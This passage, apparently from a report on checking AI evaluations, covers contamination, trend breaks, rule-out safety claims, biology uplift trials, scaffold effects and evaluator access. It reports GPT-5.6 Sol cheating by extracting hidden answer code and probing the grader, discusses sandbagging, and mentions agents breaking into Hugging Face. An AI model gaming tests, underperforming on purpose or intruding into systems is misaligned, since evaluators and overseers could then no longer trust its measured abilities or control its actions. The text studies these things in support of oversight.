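Comparisons between models are more reliable than the figures for individual models. A METR researcher, replying to the critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, explained that the wide uncertainty intervals come largely from the choice of tasks. Since all the models attempt the same tasks, much of that uncertainty is shared, and the differences between models are generally significant.

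### Testing with new questions

A score well above the predicted one may come from memorised answers. The tester can check by giving the model and comparable models new questions, which must match the old ones in subject, format and difficulty.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to check results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. With 1,200 questions in each test and scores near 80%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a drop of 4 points is unlikely to be chance. With 200 questions in each, the standard error would be 4 points, and the same drop could easily be chance.

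The comparison depends on the two sets being equivalent, which is hard to achieve for long tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR recalculated models' 50% time horizons using only the private ones. Most changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. This looks like contamination. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

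Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR also notes that RE-Bench rewards optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and that Opus 4.6 does well on other optimisation tasks. The private tasks were a different mixture, so removing the public ones also removed some of the kinds of task the model does best. A new set of private optimisation tasks would distinguish skill at optimisation from training on the public tasks, but writing long tasks and timing people on them is slow and expensive.

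Evaluators can also audit the old questions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder, the auditors examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

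At least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, therefore had faulty tests, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If those tests rejected every honest solution, a flawless programmer would score at most 84%, and a model could score higher only by knowing details of the expected solution that the problem didn't mention. In practice the ceiling is less strict, because a faulty test may still accept some correct answers. The auditors picked the problems that models found hardest, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362.

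SWE-bench Verified is still one of the inputs to the ECI, and questions that have leaked to many developers are a particular problem for such an index. If most of the models used to fit a benchmark have seen its answers, the fit underestimates the benchmark's difficulty, and the models' inflated scores match the predictions.

### Results that break the trend

A score can also be compared with the scores of earlier models. When ARC Prize released its ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best result from a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. All three results come from the same Standard harness, which matters because the scaffold has a large effect on scores in this benchmark. The 30.2% was a verified score on games that ARC Prize does not publish, though someone who expected slow progress after the March result might have dismissed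 it as an error or cheating.

Part of the surprise comes from measuring progress in percentage points. The best score rose by about 30 points from March to July, and six more weeks at that rate would have taken it to 40%. Extending the trend in the logit of the score instead gives 66%, much closer to the actual 62.7%. Under the ECI formula, the logit rises at a steady rate if ability does. Three scores are too few to show that progress was this regular, and nobody could have extrapolated a trend in March, when there was only one score. But extrapolating raw percentages from the bottom of a benchmark is likely to give too low a forecast.

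Combining many benchmarks avoids this problem, but a combined trend can also change. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models had risen by 0.55 units a year. An extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, because reasoning models were about to arrive.

They also tried to detect such changes automatically, by fitting a line with one bend and raising an alarm if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. In simulated data, this method usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the rate hadn't changed. In the real data, it found a bend in spring 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the threshold, so the rule, applied strictly, would have missed the change, even though METR's time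 horizons also suggest an acceleration of similar size that year.

A trend can't be used to check a result that falls outside the range the test measures reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a new model's estimate is 40 hours and the trend predicts 20, METR's tasks cannot establish whether the model is really above the trend.

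A departure from the trend should prompt an investigation when it is larger than the usual scatter around the line. A smaller departure is enough if the model's scores on related tests have not changed or if only the developer has run the test. The investigator would check that the old and new results used the same scaffold and edition of the benchmark, look for cheating in the logs, and test the model on private or new questions. Being off the trend is not a reason to reject a result that passes these checks.

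Revising the trend itself requires more evidence, because one accurate score may reflect a single unusual model. The case is stronger when other developers' models also score above the old trend line, or when the improvement has a known cause that will continue, as it did with reasoning models. On ARC-AGI-3, the July result could have been peculiar to Anthropic, but Astra's result, from a different company six weeks later, made that unlikely. By then, a forecaster had good reason to abandon any expectation based on March and to predict a wide range for the next model.

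Astra also broke a trend in how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 had forecast that the time horizon of models working this way could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra probably reached 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks, but AISI's separate estimate, based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes. Because the two estimates agree, a fault in either test is unlikely to explain the result. Results from the next few models will be needed to tell whether progress has become faster or has made a single jump.

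## Safety evaluations that conclude a model cannot do something

A company may want to release a model on the grounds that it could not carry out a major cyberattack or help an amateur make a biological weapon. A *rule-out claim* is a conclusion like this, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It requires an upper bound on the model's capability, but a test score alone gives only a lower bound. The evaluator therefore also needs evidence about how much capability the test could have missed.

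### The argument for an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what evidence has to establish to support the conclusion that a model cannot do something. The evaluator replaces whoever or whatever might cause harm with a stand-in at least as dangerous, then measures what the stand-in achieves.

To test whether a model could be misused, a red team tries to get it to do dangerous work. How much the team's failure shows depends on how its labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the terrorists who might try this alone, and its members are probably more skilled, so if the team fails, the terrorists probably would too. But if the model's weights are public, the team would have to represent everyone in the world who works on machine learning, which it could not do.

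If the concern is the model's own behavior, evaluators prompt or fine-tune the model to bring out its best performance and treat the result as a stand-in for how it would perform in real use. This is meant to cover the possibility that the model held back in the original test.

The argument depends on several premises, and each can fail:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The testers are at least as good at elicitation as anyone who might misuse the model | The attackers have more time, money or skill |
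| Conditions after release match those of the test | Someone publishes a better scaffold or training method |
| The evaluator has thought of every reason the model might underperform | The model copies how a person would do the task, although another strategy would suit it better |
| If the model underperforms on the test, it also does so on the training examples | It holds back only on a few important tasks, and the training examples include none of them |
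| Training penalises underperformance | The graders cannot tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best |
| Training removes whatever it penalises | There are too few examples, or the model holds back too rarely for training to have much effect |
| The test tasks resemble the real ones | The real task is easier in some way that the evaluator overlooked |

The fourth premise can fail by bad luck. Suppose an evaluator collects ten dangerous tasks, picks five at random for fine-tuning and keeps the other five for the test. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test. The evaluator then never fine-tunes the model on it and mistakes the low score for a lack of ability.

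Human demonstrations can also be a poor guide to a model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than one that found its own strategy.

An evaluator can instead argue that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging. If it held back on a few tasks, its scores on them would be oddly low compared with the rest. If it held back on many, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve those skills would probably remove the behavior. This argument works only when the evaluator knows what score to expect, and nobody knows that for some dangerous skills. Redwood Research's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a probe. The argument's author also doubted that models of the time could plan to sandbag reliably, though some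 of the frontier models that Jang and colleagues examined in 2026 reasoned explicitly about holding back.

Even a sound upper bound applies only to the conditions of the test. To allow for later improvement, the developer has to forecast how far the capability will rise and repeat the test as scaffolds and training methods advance. Repeating the test is most useful when the model runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can restrict the model if the score rises but cannot recall one whose weights are public.

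### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR combined several kinds of evidence to argue that OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and could not acquire resources, keep them and evade shutdown. Because a developer may use its next models internally before anyone outside sees them, METR also tried to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI could reach over the following six months.

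| Evidence | Result | Dependence on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) | METR ran the tests on a model that OpenAI supplied |
| Two long programming tasks, marked by hand | The model failed all five attempts at each | As above |
| Reasoning traces | No sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts | METR read them, but OpenAI gave access and vouched for the training |
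| Other benchmarks | A mild improvement on GPT-5 | OpenAI supplied scores |
| Developer assurances | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant capabilities or withheld powerful elicitation methods | Entirely dependent, and METR did not verify them |
| Extrapolated trend | At most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 | METR's own measurements, with confidential information from OpenAI behind some assumptions |

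The measured time horizon and the trend are the most independent of these, but both still depend on OpenAI to provide the right model. A week into the two-week evaluation, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, so METR had to collect its main results again.

METR also checked whether its time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes might be too low. It had marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting them as successes would raise the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks instead would raise it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together give 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR did not consider even this higher estimate close to a dangerous level.

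A test also has to be hard enough that a much more capable model would score higher. To check this, METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task into one hypothetical agent, which had a time horizon of about 10 hours. The suite could therefore have measured a time horizon well above 2 hours 42 minutes, although the 10-hour figure is too high because it includes every model's luckiest results.

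The reasoning traces are weaker evidence. METR read 30 of the transcripts by hand and used another model to search the other 51 for signs of sandbagging. The second model flagged seven, all of them false alarms. The same method had caught 79% of an earlier set of artificial examples. A model could also sandbag without writing about it, and METR describes its evidence on deliberate underperformance as weak. The check also depends on OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, because such training would make the traces less informative.

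To extrapolate the trend, METR:

1. used bootstrapping to get many plausible pairs of a current time horizon and a growth rate for OpenAI's models
2. moved the starting date back 60 days, in case OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally
3. projected each pair forward and took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

This calculation gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for either danger. It warned that a breakthrough in methods or an unusually large increase in compute could break the trend. The later estimate of about 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is well below the bound, but one public model is a limited test because the forecast was also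 meant to cover internal models.

The inference from 20 hours to "not dangerous" relies mostly on judgement. METR argues that reviewing and correcting AI-written code usually takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. If so, even an AI that wrote code instantly would make them less than ten times as fast, and a tenfold speedup would require nearly full automation with little oversight. METR also observed that agents perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

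Later data give this premise some support. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI, that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. But the gap between benchmarks and practice is not a fixed safety margin, because it may shrink as models improve, and because a person can handle the untidy parts of a project and leave the model only the kind of work it is good at.

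### GPT-5.6 Sol

Seven months later, the measured time horizon was of little use. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with ReAct. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the marking program would test.

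METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how these attempts are scored:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 | 5 to 40 | Sol could not have done those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | The remaining tasks are enough to judge by |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given | Sol could have done all of them honestly |

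METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is sensible for a lower bound. An upper bound should count it as success, because a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the work. This choice changed the estimate by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by a factor of at least 24 for Sol.

METR considers none of the three robust, because the result depends so heavily on how it detects and scores cheating. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, even the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

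The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is less independent than in the earlier case. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend shows what to expect of a typical new model, so it cannot show whether this one is an exception. The measured time horizon is too uncertain to make up for these weaknesses, because even the lowest of the three estimates has an interval that reaches 40 hours, twice the level that METR had treated as safe for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

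### Written tests and laboratory work in biology

Developers often assess biological risk in the system cards they publish with new models, using written tests and expert judgement. These methods show whether a model has relevant knowledge. Leading models do better than human experts on several written tests. But someone who wants to misuse the knowledge would also have to get it out of the model and apply it in a laboratory.

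Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do laboratory tasks that represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

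The trial mainly measured how many participants completed the core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

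Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in an analysis designed after seeing the results, which estimates that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

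A model can answer an expert's question correctly and still be of little use to a novice, so the trial does not refute the written tests. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos teach manual techniques better than text.

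The written tests do not refute the trial either. They contain no laboratory work, so a high score cannot show that novices would succeed. The tests are more useful for ruling out a danger when the score is low, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge after thorough elicitation is unlikely to help a novice much. Once a model does very well on the tests, the developer needs evidence from practical work to rule the danger out.

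This trial's result is not a suitable upper bound for that purpose. The participants had four hours of training in using models and eight weeks to finish, whereas a determined attacker could practise for longer, find help or use specialised software. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial could also overstate the danger, because the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

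### How scaffolds and question formats change safety scores

A rule-out claim may not hold for a product that wraps the same model in different software, known as a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures how much scaffolds change safety scores. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses.

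Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Much of that drop may come from the way the scaffold changed the questions. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually removed the options before passing on the parts. To examine the effect of format, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without options:

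| Benchmark | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

A program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps include differences in marking. They don't show that the models behaved more safely in one format.

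The effects also varied widely between models. Map-reduce lowered the overall safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 15.5 points and of DeepSeek V3.2 by 15.1, but slightly raised those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4. On sycophancy alone, Opus scored 16.8 points worse and Llama 18.8 points better. An evaluator who corrected for the average drop of 7.3 points would have accounted for less than half of Opus's overall drop. Gringras therefore recommends testing each model in every setup where people will use it.

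These benchmarks measure how models tend to behave, not dangerous capabilities, so the results do not show that a hacking score would move by the same amount. Opus also helped write the testing software, which might have affected its own results, but the average drop under map-reduce stayed at 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out.

### How large the safety margin should be

A safety margin is the distance between the measured result and the level at which the evaluator would consider the model dangerous. It has to cover errors in measurement, imperfect elicitation and improvement before the next test. For time horizons, which tend to grow by multiplication, a simple cautious estimate is

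H × e × 2^(t/d)

- H is the upper end of the interval for the measured time horizon.
- e is the largest factor by which better elicitation might plausibly raise it.
- t is the time until the next test.
- d is the time in which the trend doubles.

The claim that a model cannot do something holds if the result is below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is 40 hours, H is 8 hours, and the trend is a doubling every four months.

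| Possible gain from better elicitation (e) | Months until next test | Cautious estimate (hours) | Below 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4 | 21 | Yes |
| 3 times | 4 | 48 | No |
| 3 times | 2 | 34 | Yes |

The margin therefore has to grow in proportion to e, the possible gain from better elicitation. When e doubles, the highest measured time horizon that still supports the claim falls by half. An evaluator who cannot leave so large a margin can reduce e by trying more scaffolds and fine-tuning, or can test again sooner.

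Evaluators can partly base e on experience with similar models and tasks. If several well-designed setups give about the same result, a small e may be enough. If the evaluator's methods recovered only half of the hidden performance in trials on models with known abilities, e should be at least 2. An evaluator who has tried only one setup should choose a much larger value. An e of 3 would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on buffer-overflow flaws rose fourteenfold with a new scaffold. If nobody can name a plausible upper limit for e, even a very low score does not support a rule-out claim.

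Anthropic's claims about automated research show how quickly a model's margin below a capability threshold can disappear. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited METR to examine the claim. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

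The estimate rose as the data came to include newer models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and that METR's corresponding figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders who used only public models would have underestimated the change.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. It also warns that the underlying benchmarks cover easily checked tasks, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. The August claim could have been correct when Anthropic made it. But a range of 1.3 to 3 extends well past the threshold of 2, so by October these figures could no longer rule out that Anthropic had crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic already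 had.

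## Deciding how much the checks are worth together

An outsider who has re-run a test, fine-tuned the model and compared its score with the trend has to combine the results into one judgement. Each further check adds evidence only to the extent that it can go wrong for different reasons than the earlier ones. Two checks with the same fault can both pass a false claim, so the number of checks passed is a poor measure of the support for a claim.

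### How much a second check adds

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that M is as capable as its 62% score on benchmark B suggests, and another laboratory then repeats the test. Assume that such re-runs confirm 90% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones, perhaps because some models have memorised B's answers. Of 100 similar claims, 30 would be right, and 27 of those would pass. The other 70 would be wrong, and 21 of those would pass. So 27 of the 48 claims that pass would be right, and if the re-run confirms M's result, the probability that the claim is right rises from 30% to 56%.

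The outsider then tests M on newly written questions. If this check has the same error rates but its errors are independent, it passes about 24 of the 27 right claims and 6 of the 21 wrong ones, which raises the probability that the claim is right from 56% to 79%. Running B's original questions again would leave the probability at 56% if the memorised answers guaranteed the same result.

| Results | Probability that the claim is right |
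|---|---|
| No checks yet | 30% |
| Re-run passes | 56% |
| Re-run passes, and so does a repeat with exactly the same faults | 56% |
| Two checks with some faults in common both pass | 62% |
| Re-run and new questions both pass, with independent errors | 79% |
| Re-run passes but new questions fail, with independent errors | 16% |

The 62% figure is based on the assumption that a shared fault lets 20% of wrong claims pass both checks, and that all other errors are independent. Adding more checks with the same fault could never raise the probability above 68%, because that 20% of wrong claims would pass every one of them.

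Real checks rarely come with known error rates, but a tester can sometimes estimate them. Epoch AI's re-run of GPT-5 on GPQA Diamond would pass about 95% of accurate scores and miss a 3-point overstatement about three times in four. If the reported score had a 30% chance of being accurate before the re-run, a pass raises that to only about 35% when the alternative is a 3-point overstatement. The re-run would miss a 6-point overstatement only about one time in five, so a pass raises the probability to about two thirds when that is the alternative. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence against a large overstatement than against a small one.

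### Faults that checks have in common

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske used the term *convergent validity* for agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Two questionnaires about shyness may agree because people describe themselves the same way on both. Agreement between a questionnaire and classmates' observations is better evidence, because the two methods have less in common.

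Campbell and Fiske also recommended measuring several traits by several methods, which can show when scores agree because of the method. If questionnaire scores for shyness and honesty rise and fall together almost as closely as two different measures of shyness do, the questionnaire is probably the reason. Similarly, most of the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when the tester stopped listing the answer options.

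Checks on AI systems often share more than their descriptions suggest:

| Shared element | How the checks could agree on a wrong result | A check without that weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | M has memorised answers, which help it in every scaffold | New questions of the same kind |
| Marking | The same faulty program marks every run | Experts mark a sample by hand |
| Access to the model | The developer supplies every tester with the wrong version | An ordinary customer tests the public release |
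| The developer's advice | Every tester relies on the same assurance or recommended settings | Someone who has not seen the advice designs the test |
| An AI system that reads the logs | It misses the same sign of cheating every time | People read a random sample of logs |

The last of these is becoming more common because the logs are too long for people to read. Three researchers investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of these analysis agents often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident. Another team that used the same agents for its analysis might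 well repeat those mistakes.

A tester checking whether a developer misreported a score should use the developer's questions, but one measuring M's capability should change as much of the test as possible.

### When the checks disagree

Averaging conflicting results is usually a mistake, because they may describe different things. OpenAI's 25% for o3 on FrontierMath and Epoch AI's 10% probably came from different models and budgets, so their average of 17.5% would describe neither. Looking for the cause of the disagreement is better, starting with the cheapest test that could distinguish between the likely explanations.

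| Conflict | Likeliest explanations | Cheapest next test |
|---|---|---|
| An outside re-run scores lower than the developer's report | Different settings, scaffold or budget; errors by the provider; a different version of the model | Read the failed runs for errors and cut-off answers, then repeat a few dozen questions with the developer's exact settings |
| Fine-tuning scores well above prompting | Poor prompts; the training taught the skill; sandbagging | Put a few worked answers in the prompt, then fine-tune on just one |
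| The score is above the capability boundary | Different test conditions; leaked questions or practice; distillation; better training methods | Run the model through the procedure used to fit the boundary |
| One benchmark is out of line with the others | If high, leaked questions or a real speciality; if low, a faulty tool, refusals or sandbagging | Read a sample of logs, then try a similar benchmark that the developer did not report |

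AISI described a similar procedure for its own tests, in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying increase in capability, AISI spends another week or two on tailored elicitation and some expert probing. Large jumps or worrying findings at that stage lead to full expert testing, and sometimes to trials with human participants, which can take several weeks.

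Reserving the high-effort tests for surprising or worrying results saves work, but a poorly elicited model may not produce such results. AISI did not establish how often its low-effort tests miss a capability. A tester who wants to rule out a capability therefore needs to do thorough elicitation even when all the low-effort checks agree.

### What outsiders need to know

Each check depends on information that only the original tester or the developer may have. An outsider needs:

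- the exact model version and the date of the test, to run the same model
- the prompts, tools and scaffold, to reproduce the conditions
- the budget for each task, to tell whether the model ran out of tokens or time
- the number of runs, to judge how much of a difference could be chance
- the selection rule, meaning how the tester chose the reported result from everything they tried, to allow for lucky picks
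- the training compute, or the model size, data and hardware needed to estimate it, to compare the score with those of similar models.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for academic papers that covers most of this. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three details: the exact model version, whether reasoning was on, or whether the paper claims to describe the best available AI or only a particular class of model. They estimate that reporting all three takes about two sentences. The checklist does not ask for training compute, which academic testers seldom know. Its separate specification has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and the test date, and the two rules are not yet reconciled.

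Few papers would meet the full standard. Gringras and Salahshoor could work out which settings applied in 3,052 papers, and 36 of those (1.2%) disclosed every applicable setting. The share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026. About 72% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had access to any.

Gringras and Salahshoor's main result is that the median paper tests a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one available. This result also shows how to judge a finding by what its checks share. They had a DeepSeek language model read each paper's title and abstract, and the full text of 4,766 papers. For each paper, they subtracted the highest ECI score among the tested models from that of the best public model on the date of the test. When a paper gave no date, they assumed that testing took place 180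 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

They then replaced the ECI with two other measures of capability, one based on people's votes in LMArena and the other on a separate collection of benchmarks. The papers still lagged, and the lag still grew. But all three versions made the same assumption about when testing took place. The median gap is 14.84 points if testing took place on the day of publication, but 3.83 if it took place a year earlier. All three also relied on the same AI reader. Two people checked its work on a small sample, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that AI readers can agree with each other and still share the same mistakes. The evidence that the papers lag is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how far they lag.

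A related finding depended on the measure. Among papers that tested a lesser model when a better one from the same family was available, the median shortfall was 12.63 ECI points, but it was zero on the separate benchmark collection. Most of these papers had tested GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 would exclude that pair and cut the median shortfall to 8.54 ECI points.

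Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used more outdated models than papers with positive conclusions, and found no significant difference.

### Who gets access

Outsiders need only the published settings to re-run a public model, but they need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model or one without its safeguards. Government institutes such as AISI negotiate access with companies, and some also work through contractors. By February 2025 the American institute had chosen Scale AI as its first independent evaluator, according to the company's announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Developers could have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

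Competitors can also test each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. A competitor has little reason to rate a rival's model too favorably, so its errors are more independent of the developer's, though it may have reasons to be harsh.

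In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR does not always agree with the developers it works with. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and overly broad questions (METR, 2026).

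In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The table summarises what followed, based on announcements by the companies and evaluators and on reports in NDTV (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*), ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and Mother Jones.

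| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessment by six staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the report chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays for the work |
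| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models undermine attempts to control them; six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information and selects which staff they can speak to |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
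| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The four projects at OpenAI mostly concern how models behave and whether the company would notice a problem. None has the stated task of reproducing OpenAI's capability scores. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but without the model's architecture it may be unable to estimate training compute from the number of parameters.

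Critics argue that OpenAI has given outside assessors less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the evaluators credible and their projects valuable, but agrees that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

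These limits affect how much several assessments are worth together. If OpenAI withheld the same document from all four assessors, their conclusions would not be evidence about its contents, even if they all agreed. Readers can allow for such a gap only if they know about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the assessment agreement. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions but cannot reveal what they cover.

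The companies also choose their own evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and tokens that the developers provide. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

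All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, in which several leading AI companies committed to outside assessment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but more specific. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one.

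### The case against wider access

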